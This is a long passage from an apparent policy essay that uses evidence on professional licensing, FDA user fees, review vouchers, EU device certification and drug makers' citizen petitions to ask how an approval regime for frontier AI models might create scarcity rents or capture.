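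Owners of the better cars would want a higher standard. If the standard were $1,000, the average car on offer would be worth $2,250 to a buyer, and competition among buyers would push the price up to that. The remaining sellers would get $250 more per car. Owners of cars worth between $667 and $1,000 would have to keep them, even though buyers value those cars more than the owners do.

In Leland's model, a higher standard also makes the service scarcer, which raises the price further. The profession counts the higher price as a gain and ignores what customers lose. Leland thought a profession could set its standard too low but was more likely to set it too high. In his analysis, a standard does the most good where buyers care a lot about quality and providing it costs little.

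Bar exams offer a way to test whether professions behave like this. *The Impact of Potential Labor Supply on Licensing Exam Difficulty* (Pagliero, 2013) collected the pass marks of 37 American states whose exams share a common scale. The marks differ so much that 79% of a typical group of candidates would pass under Alabama's, but only 39% under California's.

Pagliero tested whether states make the bar exam harder when more people want to become lawyers. A hard exam also deters candidates, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so he used the number of students who had started law school in the state three years earlier, before they could have known about a change in the pass mark. He found that doubling the number of candidates goes with an exam about 8% harder, which cuts the pass rate from 73% to 36%. He calculates that this offsets about half of the extra passes.

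The offset may be larger than that, because the harder exam applies to every candidate, not just the additional ones. If 100 candidates become 200 and the pass rate falls to 36%, the state gets 72 new lawyers, compared with 73 before. However, the estimate is uncertain, because only 14 of the states changed their pass mark and a simpler method that does not use law school intake gives a pass rate of 61%.

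Boards that cared only about the public might also raise the pass mark when candidates were plentiful, since they could be choosier without leaving clients short of lawyers. Pagliero acknowledged that almost any theory of licensing predicts some response. In an earlier paper, *What is the objective of professional licensing?* (2011), he had tried to separate the two motives using the salaries of newly qualified lawyers, and the results favoured capture over the public interest. The stakes for clients are modest but real. Abolishing the bar exam would increase the supply of lawyers by 16%, according to research by the law professor Kyle Rozema that ABA Journal described in *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?*

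Italy changed who marks its bar exam, which narrowed the differences in difficulty between districts but did not remove them. Candidates in all 26 districts answer the same written questions, but until 2004 local committees, which included practising lawyers, marked the papers. In 2001 about 93% of candidates passed in Reggio Calabria, in the poorer south, compared with 28% in Milan. The reform sent each district's papers to another district chosen at random. Buonanno, Pagliero and Puca (2026), in *Entry rules and fairness in regulated professions*, estimated that before the reform, an average candidate's chance of failing ranged from 30% in the easiest district to 79% in the hardest. Afterwards the range was 54% to 78%.

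The exam became much fairer, but the average chance of failing rose from 54% to 65%. Taking the decision away from local incumbents made the easy districts stricter and left the strict ones largely unchanged. Committees that included lawyers still marked the exam. Local associations do not always want fewer members, because a larger membership brings in more fees and gives the association more influence.

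### Dentists, teeth-whiteners and the Supreme Court

Around 2003, salons and mall kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists. From 2006 the board sent the newcomers and their suppliers at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. Some of the letters warned the recipients that they were committing a crime, and most recipients stopped.

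The Federal Trade Commission sued, and *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* reached the Supreme Court in 2015. The Court observed that most of the dentists' complaints were about low prices and few mentioned harm to customers. The board argued that as a state agency it was exempt from antitrust law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The dissenting justices replied that the board was a state agency, and therefore exempt, even if the state had designed it badly.

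Under the ruling, professionals may still sit on boards and set strict standards, but someone with no stake in the market must be able to overrule them. Congress could grant a federal AI certifier immunity by statute, but any self-regulatory organisation governed mainly by approved developers would have the same conflict of interest.

North Carolina's board was typical. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, surveyed roughly 1,800 state licensing boards for a 2017 article, *Foxes at the Henhouse*. The law required about 85% of them to have a majority of licence holders. Friedman had used similar figures in 1962, so half a century of criticism had changed little.

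Rebecca Haw Allensworth's 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*, describes how occupational licensing boards behave, based on years of attending their meetings and interviewing people involved. Boards were often harsh with outsiders, such as applicants with minor criminal records or unlicensed people doing simple work. They were much gentler with licensed colleagues who had harmed the public, including doctors who had prescribed opioids recklessly. This evidence comes from observation, much of it in a few states. But a concern for safety doesn't easily explain why boards would be strict with entrants and lenient with incumbents. The pattern also suggests checking whether an AI certifier ever withdraws an approval.

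### The limit on medical residencies

In most of these cases, a profession made its standard harder to meet or expanded the work reserved for its members. American doctors faced a shortage of training places, the kind of capacity shortage that matters most for AI certification. After medical school, a doctor must train in a hospital as a resident before any state will grant a full licence. The number of residencies therefore limits the number of new doctors, however many graduates are competent. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays hospitals much of the cost of this training.

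For most of the 1980s and 1990s, experts predicted a surplus of doctors. In 1980 a federal advisory committee forecast that the United States would have 145,000 more than it needed by 2000. Many people also expected demand for specialists to fall under managed care, in which insurers restrict treatment to save money. In early 1997 the American Medical Association and five other medical organisations warned of a serious oversupply. They asked the government to cut the number of first-year residencies it funded from about 25,000 towards the number of American medical graduates, about 17,500. Foreign-trained doctors filled most of the extra places, so they would have borne most of the cut.

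The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 limited the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital to about the number it had in 1996. Congress was also trying to save money, so it might have done this without the AMA. The limit applied only to funding, so hospitals could still train more residents at their own expense, and many did. The total number of residents rose from about 100,000 in the late 1990s to more than 150,000 in the early 2020s, although part of that increase came from a merger with the separate system for training osteopathic doctors.

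Within a decade, experts were predicting a shortage instead. The AMA also changed its position and now supports the Resident Physician Shortage Reduction Act, a repeatedly introduced bill that would fund 14,000 more residency places over seven years. Congress has added far fewer, with 1,000 in December 2020 and another 200 two years later.

The rent explanation predicts the 1997 request, since existing doctors would have faced fewer competitors. The later change is harder to explain this way, because doctors still earn more when there are fewer of them. The simplest reading is that the AMA believed the forecasts both times. But the two positions also cost its members little. Taxpayers would pay for the new places, and new residents provide hospitals with cheap labour for years before they become competitors. The AMA has continued to campaign against laws that would bring competition much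 sooner by letting nurse practitioners do more of a doctor's work without supervision.

The limit's persistence matters more for AI. By the 2010s the profession that had asked for the limit wanted it relaxed, as did hospitals and medical schools. It stayed in place because lifting it would cost the government money and keeping it required no vote. A shortage of approvals can persist in the same way, long after incumbents have stopped defending it.

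### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers differ from licensed professionals most obviously in size. One dentist gains almost nothing when one kiosk closes, so dentists needed a board to act for them. A large AI developer can gain enough from a rival's delay to act alone. Keeping incumbents off the certifier's board would therefore remove one route to influence but leave others open. AI also has fewer potential entrants. Thousands of people can train as opticians when opticians' pay rises, which turns most of the premium into a return on training, whereas few companies can build a frontier model. A rent from scarce approvals could therefore last longer than the study of state licences implies, and its size can't be estimated from the 15% wage effect.

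The evidence on quality is the least applicable to AI. Nearly all of it concerns customers, but an AI customer may be the person causing the harm, and could be satisfied with a model that helped them break into a hospital's computers. Kleiner and Soltas accept that harm to bystanders may justify licensing in some occupations, such as construction. The midwifery laws show that licensing can prevent deaths that customers could not have foreseen, but the people at risk were the midwives' own patients. None of these studies measured harm to strangers, let alone catastrophic harm, so their finding that licensing often does more harm than good is not enough to decide whether a frontier model should need approval.

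Lawyers and taxi medallion owners hold lasting permissions, so the evidence about them applies more closely to approval of firms than to approval of individual products. Lawyers who are already licensed don't have to retake the bar exam when it gets harder, but an AI developer that needed approval for each model would soon have to pass the harder test itself.

The residency limit needs the least adjustment to apply to AI, because it restricted capacity without changing what a doctor had to know. Congress fixed a number when experts expected demand to fall, and had no procedure for raising it when demand grew. If an AI law funded enough reviewers for the models of 2026 but required a new vote for each later increase, it would repeat the mistake in a market that changes much faster.

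## Drug and device approval: who pays for more review capacity

In 1992 established American drug makers agreed to pay for more safety reviewers, even though those reviewers would also speed up their competitors' applications. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents want reviews to stay scarce. Under the law they accepted, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), a company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, and the FDA uses the money to review every company's new drugs.

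No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so even established companies must wait for each new product to be reviewed. Before 1992, taxpayers alone paid for the reviews, and the FDA had too few reviewers. The median approval took 29 months in 1987, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an overview for emergency physicians. Drug makers had opposed fees in the 1980s because they expected Congress to cut the agency's budget by the same amount. A 1992 law let the FDA collect fees only while Congress kept up its own funding, and it reserved the fees for drug reviews, with a plan to hire about 600 more staff.

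In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. By 1997 it was to answer 90% of ordinary applications within twelve months, and 90% of those for drugs expected to be a major advance within six. Congress then shortened the ordinary limit to ten months, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. Companies pay the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the application.

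Fast review was valuable to these companies because of patents. A US patent normally lasts twenty years from the date of application, and a company usually applies long before its clinical trials end, so a slow review leaves less time to sell the drug before others may copy it. The law restores some of that time, up to a limit.

PDUFA fees paid for reviews of new drugs. Makers of cheap generic copies, the rivals that drug makers feared most, waited in a separate queue that got none of the money. PDUFA is therefore good evidence that incumbents will pay for review capacity they use themselves, but weak evidence that they would pay to let in companies selling the same product.

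### What faster reviews were worth

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Congress also created faster routes for some drugs, so fees were not the only cause. In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that extra reviewers explained much of the improvement up to then, whether fees or taxes paid their salaries.

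Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues pointed out in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that the FDA can meet its deadlines by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. Faster answers could therefore have been faster rejections. That doesn't seem to have been the usual result, because the share of drugs that eventually won approval rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to the overview for emergency physicians. A critic could also read that rise as a sign that the FDA had become less strict.

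*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that patients and companies gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years from having drugs sooner. It put the loss from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years at most, even if faster reviews had caused all of that harm. The version published in 2008 valued the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, of which drug makers received $7 billion to $11 billion. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

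The harm may have been much larger. Philipson and colleagues counted it from reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most bad reactions go unreported. They attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller that went on sale in 1999 and left the market in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared the medical records of people taking different painkillers and estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died, and each death took the 16.2 years of life that Philipson and colleagues assumed, patients lost at least 627,000 life-years to Vioxx alone, twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews of all drugs together.

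But the fees caused only the harm that a slower review would have prevented. The trials that revealed Vioxx's danger ended after it went on sale, so another year of review would probably have delayed its approval but not prevented it. If Vioxx had still left the market in 2004, patients would have taken it for about four years instead of five. That might have saved 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, a range that overlaps with the estimated gain. PDUFA probably did more good than harm, but approving one harmful, widely used product can cancel much of the benefit of years of faster approvals.

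### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months had more safety problems later. After the FDA found errors in their data, they published revised figures, which KFF Health News covered in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

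Part of the gap may arise simply because drugs with doubtful evidence take longest to review and are still under review when the deadline approaches. But difficulty alone may not account for the gap, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer.

A bigger weakness is that the result rests on very few drugs, about 13 in the deadline group and 11 in the other. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, re-examined a later version of the study, corrected its data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer, but the criticism doesn't depend on who made it. With so few drugs, a real effect could also easily fail to reach significance, so the deadline effect is still a reasonable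 worry, though it hasn't been established.

In a passage that Psychiatric Times quotes, Carpenter and his co-authors argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. If they are right, a legislature that sets a deadline without paying for the reviewers to meet it replaces a queue with rushed decisions, and any deadlines for AI review would need to come with fees that pay for enough reviewers.

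Critics in 1992 also warned that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it regulates. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on new-drug reviews in 2008. By the 2025 financial year, they made up more than 70% of its total budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Every five years, the agency and the industry negotiate behind closed doors over how to use the money, and Congress then renews the law. Patients' groups and academics have had separate meetings with the FDA since 2003. A trade association represents small biotechnology firms in the negotiations, but companies that have not yet been founded cannot take part.

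The fee has grown from $100,000 in 1993 to $2.4 million in 2016 and about $4.7 million in 2026. It still keeps out few entrants, because clinical trials cost far more and a small company can usually get its first fee waived.

### Generic makers pay to admit direct rivals

Generic drugs are a harder test, because extra reviewers let in companies that sell the same product. In October 2012, 2,866 applications for generic drugs were waiting at the FDA, and a typical approval took about two and a half years. Congress had just passed the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA), under which generic makers agreed to pay about $300 million a year. The fees included a one-off charge of about $17,400 for each application already in the backlog. The FDA promised that by 2017 it would answer 90% of new applications within ten months.

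The companies had negotiated these terms, although each new approval can cost an existing seller a lot of money. A 2019 FDA analysis found that with one generic maker, the average generic price was 39% lower than the brand's price before it had any competition. It was 54% lower with two generic makers, 79% lower with four, and over 95% lower with six or more. A drug's only generic seller therefore has good reason to fear a second approval.

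A large generic maker has a reason to pay for faster review, even though it brings competitors to market sooner. It sells hundreds of drugs and has dozens of applications waiting, so it loses money as an incumbent on some drugs but gains as an entrant on others. Because the price falls with every new seller, a new generic earns most of its profit in its first months, and a company stuck in a backlog may miss them.

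Some of the support also had a competitive motive. Heather Bresch, chief executive of the American generic drug maker Mylan, campaigned for the law partly because it would help pay for inspections of foreign factories, which the FDA had visited much less often than American ones. More inspections would raise some foreign rivals' costs, but they would also protect patients, since inspectors had found serious faults at factories abroad.

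Brand-name drug makers had the most to lose from faster generic approvals, yet their trade association, PhRMA, supported the law. Their support is weak evidence of goodwill, because Congress had put the generic fees in the same bill as the renewal of PDUFA, and blocking the fees would have risked delays to brand makers' own drugs. They also had other ways to hold up generic rivals, such as petitions to the FDA, so they did not need to oppose hiring reviewers. The Senate passed the bill by 92 votes to 4.

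The extra capacity took years to arrive. The FDA had to recruit and train hundreds of people while new applications kept coming, and generic makers complained to Congress that waits were getting longer. By 2017 the agency had given at least a first answer to every application in the backlog. In the 2018 financial year it approved a record 971 generics, including some that could not go on sale until a patent expired.

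Two changes in 2017 addressed concerns about competition more directly. The FDA began prioritizing applications for drugs with fewer than three approved generics, where another seller lowers the price most. It also began charging an annual fee based on how many approved generics a company held, and companies with the fewest paid a tenth of what those with the most did.

### The price of a place in the queue

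Since 2014 companies have been buying and selling the right to a faster FDA review, and the prices give a rough measure of what a delay costs. When the FDA approves certain drugs for rare childhood diseases, it gives the maker a priority review voucher, which the maker can use for a different drug or sell to another company. The FDA aims to decide on a drug with a voucher in six months instead of ten. Congress created the vouchers to encourage research into diseases with too few patients to be profitable.

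Priority review vouchers now sell for about $200 million. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold one for that amount in 2025, the highest price in almost a decade (BioSpace, *Jazz sells priority review voucher for 200m*). Cyprium Therapeutics then sold one for $205 million. Rocket Pharmaceuticals received $180 million in April 2026 (Fierce Pharma, *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*), and Egetis Therapeutics agreed in the autumn to sell one for $190 million. In November the German company BioNTech said it would pay $205 million for a voucher to use on a cancer drug, while it was closing factories and cutting up to 1,860 jobs (trend.at, *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV*, 2026).

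BioNTech is paying $205 million to save four months, or about $51 million a month, for a drug that the FDA might still reject. Saving a month is worth less than that for most drugs, because vouchers go to whichever company values speed most. Some buyers also want to overtake a particular rival. Sanofi and Regeneron paid $67.5 million in 2014 for the first voucher sold and used it for Praluent, a cholesterol drug. Amgen had applied earlier for approval of a very similar drug, but Praluent reached the market about a month before Amgen's drug did.

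A voucher's price also depends on how many vouchers there are. One sold for $350 million in 2015, and prices fell to around $100 million as more became available. They rose again after the programme lapsed in December 2024. President Trump signed its renewal on 3 February 2026, and it now runs until September 2029, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. The FDA had awarded 63 of these vouchers before the renewal. Prices have not fallen since, perhaps because few new vouchers have reached the market.

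The FDA once complained that vouchers interfered with its priorities by making it hurry reviews of drugs that were not especially urgent. It has now asked Congress to make the programme permanent. In *Enough Will They-Won't They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs*, Snow and Valentine (2026) argue that a permanent programme would help investors plan. They also report that some companies hurried their applications to beat an earlier expiry date, perhaps with less advice from the FDA than usual.

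Vouchers move a drug up the queue without adding much capacity. The buyer pays the FDA an extra fee, but nearly all of what it spends goes to another drug company. $205 million is 30% of what the FDA planned to spend on all its new-drug reviews in 2008, before adjusting for inflation. An industry that will pay this much to save four months could afford many more reviewers, but no single company has reason to pay for reviewers who serve everyone when it can buy a faster review for itself.

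Officials can also hand out fast reviews directly. In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a separate voucher for drugs that matched national priorities, such as affordability or production in America. Holders could not sell the voucher, which was meant to cut reviews to one or two months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, writes that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Critics suspected that the government favoured companies that had met Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. The FDA has awarded no vouchers under the scheme since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved it, but the health department denies this.

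The price of a tradable voucher at least shows how much companies value faster review. When officials choose who gets faster review, a company may instead obtain it through political favours that nobody can measure.

### Europe's shortage of notified bodies

The European Union made its rules for medical devices stricter before it had enough certifiers to apply them. The notified bodies that certify devices are usually private companies that charge for their work. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors caught it in 2010. In response, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and better work from notified bodies, each of which had to reapply for permission to certify.

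About 80 notified bodies certified devices in the early 2010s. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had permission to certify under them, and that number had risen to only about 50 in 2025. Nearly every device that already had a certificate needed a new one. The European Commission counted 22,793 old certificates that would expire by May 2024, including 17,095 in the final five months. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates.

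MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, found in a 2022 survey that getting a certificate usually took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. More than half of respondents planned to drop some products. These were only plans, and the companies wanted easier rules, but specialists in children's heart disease also reported losing some of the catheters they used on newborns. Few hospitals buy such devices, so a new certificate may not have been worth its price. That problem comes from compliance cost and would remain even if notified bodies had no queue.

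The EU dealt with the shortage mainly by postponing the rules, which it had already delayed by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it let manufacturers keep selling devices with old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, provided that they applied for new certificates by May 2024. This kept hospitals supplied, but it was also a form of grandfathering, since a newcomer with a safer device still has to wait for a certificate. Established companies also have less reason to improve their old devices, because a significant design change ends the exemption.

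Even so, established manufacturers complained about the shortage, because their own products were in the queue. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, commentators have focused on looser classification for some devices, new routes for breakthrough products, predictable timelines at notified bodies and an end to compulsory renewal every five years. MedTech Europe broadly supported the related changes for diagnostic tests and asked for some of them to go further, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position only in early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

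Ending routine renewals would leave notified bodies more time for new devices. Established manufacturers would also no longer have to queue to keep selling their existing devices, so they would have less reason to want more notified bodies. If they stop asking for extra capacity after the reform passes, that would support the rent explanation.

### How an honest regulator can favour early and large firms

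*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows that a regulator can approve a large company's products sooner than a newcomer's even when the company has not captured it. In Carpenter's model, the regulator keeps learning about a product while it waits, and approves it when further evidence is no longer worth the delay. It is cautious because approving a dangerous product would damage its reputation, and withdrawing the product later would not fully repair it.

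A regulator's experience with a company can shorten that company's reviews. Suppose a regulator approves a drug once it is 95% sure the drug is safe. It has seen many drugs from an established company, and nine in ten were safe, so it starts at odds of 9 to 1 that the company's next drug is safe. It knows nothing about a new company, so it starts at even odds. Each company's drug then passes a three-month test that a safe drug is ten times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. The odds for the established company's drug rise to 90 to 1, or about 99%, and the regulator approves it. The odds for the new company's drug rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%, so it needs a second three-month test even if it is just as safe.

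Being early also helps a company because patients with an untreatable disease press the regulator hardest to approve the first drug that might help them. Once they have one, they press less for the second, so the regulator can wait for more evidence. The first company then sells without competition for longer, even if it has never lobbied anyone.

So quick approvals for incumbents are not enough to prove capture. The right remedy also depends on why incumbents are approved quickly. If the regulator is captured, replacing its staff might help newcomers. If it is honest, new staff would not help, because they would know just as little about the newcomers. Newcomers would then need a cheap way to produce convincing evidence, such as tests by an independent laboratory that the regulator already trusts.

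Medical devices show the opposite pattern. The economist Ariel Dora Stern studied US approvals of high-risk devices in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017). The first company in a new device category waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. She estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

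Stern found that a device's technological novelty had little to do with how long approval took, but waits became much shorter after the FDA published clear guidelines on the evidence it required. The pioneer apparently loses time while the regulator works out how to judge a new kind of product, and its competitors then benefit from the answer without the same delay.

Drug reviewers have used similar kinds of clinical trial for decades, so they may have less to work out when a new type of drug arrives. Reviewers of frontier AI would be more like device reviewers, because the tests change as models gain new abilities. If so, the leading developer might wait longest, and those a few months behind could get through faster using methods that it had helped to establish. The leader should then want published criteria, which would also help its followers. It would no longer want them if reviewers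 relied mostly on a company's record, as in Carpenter's model.

### When strict testing is worth the wait

Approval can be delayed by the testing itself or by the wait for a tester. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town measured the value of testing coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open heart arteries. Before the EU tightened its rules, a manufacturer could sell a stent there with much less clinical evidence than the FDA required. European patients therefore got new stents earlier and had more to choose from, but doctors knew less about those stents than about the ones available to American patients.

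Grennan and Town used data on which stents doctors chose in Europe and the United States. European doctors seemed to learn about a new stent by using it, since their use of it changed as they gained experience. In the United States, trials had already provided much of that information. Grennan and Town weighed the value of better information against later access and the cost of trials, and found that American requirements were close to the best level for stents and European ones were too low.

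This supports a demanding standard even after counting the delay it causes. It also suggests that the EU was right to ask for more evidence in 2017, at least for products like stents. But it does not justify the queue that followed, because waiting for a notified body's review, unlike running a clinical trial, gives doctors no evidence about whether a stent works. The result also depends on how quickly products improve. A longer trial does patients more harm if a better device is coming out every few months, and stents changed much more slowly than AI models do.

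### When incumbents want more capacity

An incumbent's interest in faster reviews depends on whose applications are waiting. Suppose more staff would shorten every review by a month. The incumbent gains when its own applications are approved a month sooner and loses when its direct competitors' are. Ignoring fees, it should support the extra staff if its total gain across its own applications is greater than its total loss across its competitors' applications.

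In three cases, incumbent drug and device makers asked for more review capacity or helped pay for it. Brand-name drug makers in 1992 had many applications waiting, and most of the other drugs in the queue treated different diseases, so faster review offered them a large gain and little new competition. Generic makers in 2012 stood to lose much more from each competitor's approval, but they also had many applications of their own. European device makers had to renew certification for almost everything they sold. A taxi medallion owner, by contrast, has no application pending and only loses when new medallions are issued.

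A frontier developer that needed approval for each release would be more like a drug maker than a medallion owner. But the history of PDUFA suggests that it would support more review capacity only for the kind of model it sells. After 1992, generic drug applications got no similar funding for another twenty years, until generic makers agreed to pay for it themselves. If leading AI developers paid for fast reviews of their own kind of model, while open-weight models or cheaper imitations waited because nobody had funded reviewers for them, the leading developers could truthfully say that they had supported more capacity and still collect a scarcity rent.

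## How drug makers have used safety rules to delay rivals

Brand-name drug makers supported fees for generic reviews in 2012, but they kept other ways to delay a generic drug. They could object to a particular application, or refuse to sell the samples that a generic maker needed for testing. Both tactics relied on rules with a real safety purpose, and the brand-name makers were sometimes right about the danger.

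### Petitions against generic drugs

Since the 1970s, anyone has been able to file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. The procedure was partly a defence against regulatory capture, since it let ordinary people question an agency that mostly heard from industry. A brand-name drug maker can use it to ask the FDA not to approve a generic until its maker has run more tests. Such a request may be sound, because a generic that the body absorbs differently could harm patients.

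A petition can pay off even if the FDA rejects it, provided that the FDA waits to approve the generic until it has answered the petition. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with American sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. If competition cut its price by only 10%, three months' delay would be worth $198 million to its maker.

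*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examined the 124 petitions filed against generic drugs awaiting approval between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name drug makers were 108 of the 118 petitioners, or 92%. The FDA had ruled on 109 of the petitions and denied 100.

That count depends on how one classifies 23 mixed rulings, in which the FDA granted one request and refused another. Carrier and Minniti classed 17 as denials in substance. In one, the FDA refused to require extra tests of generic versions of the eye drug Restasis but "granted" a request to disclose its testing methods. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* counts mixed rulings separately. Of the 265 petitions resolved between 2008 and September 2023, the agency denied 71%, granted 4% and issued mixed rulings on 22%, while petitioners withdrew the rest. If about a quarter of the mixed rulings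 were real successes, as in Carrier and Minniti's sample, roughly one petition in ten succeeded.

A company can lose a petition that it filed in good faith, so both studies also looked at timing. Carrier and Minniti found that 39% of the brand drugs involved had a petition filed within six months of when a patent or other exclusive right expired. The FDA granted only 2% of those petitions. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired. In six cases the FDA denied a petition and approved the generic on the same day, which suggests that it had held the approval until it answered the petition. Late filing is weaker evidence by itself, because a company has little reason to object before a generic is close to market.

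Feldman and colleagues matched 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012 with the date when the FDA approved the generic. Of these, 21% arrived in the last six months before approval, although the average review took more than four years. But relative to the length of each generic's own review, the petitions were spread almost evenly from start to finish. Late filing is clearer after 2007, when 43% of petitions came in the last 30% of the review. Generic makers filed some of the petitions to keep out other generics.

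Congress had tried to stop the abuse in 2007. It told the FDA not to delay a generic because of a petition unless public health required it, and to answer within 180 days, a deadline Congress later shortened to 150. The FDA could also dismiss a petition outright if its purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue. The FDA found that test extremely hard to meet and as of 2014 had never used the power. Meanwhile, companies filed more petitions than before.

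Using its own narrow definition of delay, the FDA reported that six petitions held up eight generics between 2008 and 2015, for 9 to 138 days each. Even a few months without competition for one popular drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, put the cost of four petitions they considered baseless at $1.9 billion, including $782 million for government payers, according to Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023).

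Punishing companies afterwards has proved difficult. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued Shire ViroPharma over 43 filings to the FDA that the Commission said were meant to delay generic versions of the antibiotic Vancocin. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the Commission could not bring that kind of suit over conduct that had already ended.

In 2019 the FDA announced that it would name petitions whose main purpose was delay and refer them to the Commission. In the 2023 financial year it received only four petitions against pending applications, and none delayed any of its 841 approvals of generics and similar products. The FDA thinks the new policy may have contributed to the fall in petitions. Bills in Congress would go further. One, described in PolicySoup's *Stop STALLING Act*, would let the Commission seek penalties for baseless petitions. Another, described in PolicyRisk's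 *STOP GAMES Act of 2026*, would require petitioners to file within sixty days of learning the relevant facts.

Some petitions reveal real problems. In 2011 two drug makers, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark, asked the FDA to limit impurities in oxycodone painkillers that might damage DNA. The FDA agreed to the limits but refused to make rivals match an existing product's impurities exactly. *Petition Power* (2024) argues that petitions can also force the agency to explain its policies and correct its errors, if the petitioner can credibly threaten to sue. Abusive petitions make this harder, because the law requires the FDA to answer petitions against generics before other petitions, including some about safety.

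### Refusing to sell samples

A generic maker usually has to compare its product with the brand-name drug, so it needs samples of that drug. For most drugs, it can buy them from a wholesaler. But the FDA requires tighter control of some dangerous drugs, such as those that can cause birth defects, and may allow only certain doctors or pharmacies to handle them.

In *The CREATES Act and Covered Product Authorizations*, the FDA lawyer Sharon Coleman describes how some companies reportedly exploited these safety programmes. Some told generic makers that the programme forbade the sale of samples, or set conditions that generic makers called impossible to meet. Others forbade their wholesalers to sell to competitors. A company could also restrict distribution without any FDA safety requirement.

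After raising the price of Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015, Turing Pharmaceuticals kept generic makers from getting what they needed to make their own versions. A federal judge later found this illegal and in 2022 banned the company's founder, Martin Shkreli, from the drug industry for life. The FDA had not asked for restricted distribution of Daraprim, so Turing could not cite a safety programme as its reason.

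Even a generic maker that obtained samples normally had to negotiate a shared safety programme with the brand maker, which lost nothing by letting the talks drag on. Generic makers spent three years trying to agree on one with Jazz Pharmaceuticals for Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, before the FDA was willing to approve separate programmes, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The CREATES Act shows legislation can stop anticompetitive pharmaceutical industry practices*. It adds that by 2019 companies could not get the samples they needed for 55 generic products. *Anti-competitive practices are costing patients billions*, from the generic makers' trade group, the Association for Accessible Medicines, put the cost of such delays at more than $5 billion a year, but the group had an interest in a large figure.

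The safety argument for refusing samples had some merit, because a careless generic maker could harm volunteers in a comparison test. *Don't sell out safety* criticised an earlier bill that would have let a sale go ahead automatically if the FDA had not ruled within sixty days. This objection was fair, because an overworked agency's failure to reply is not evidence that a test is safe.

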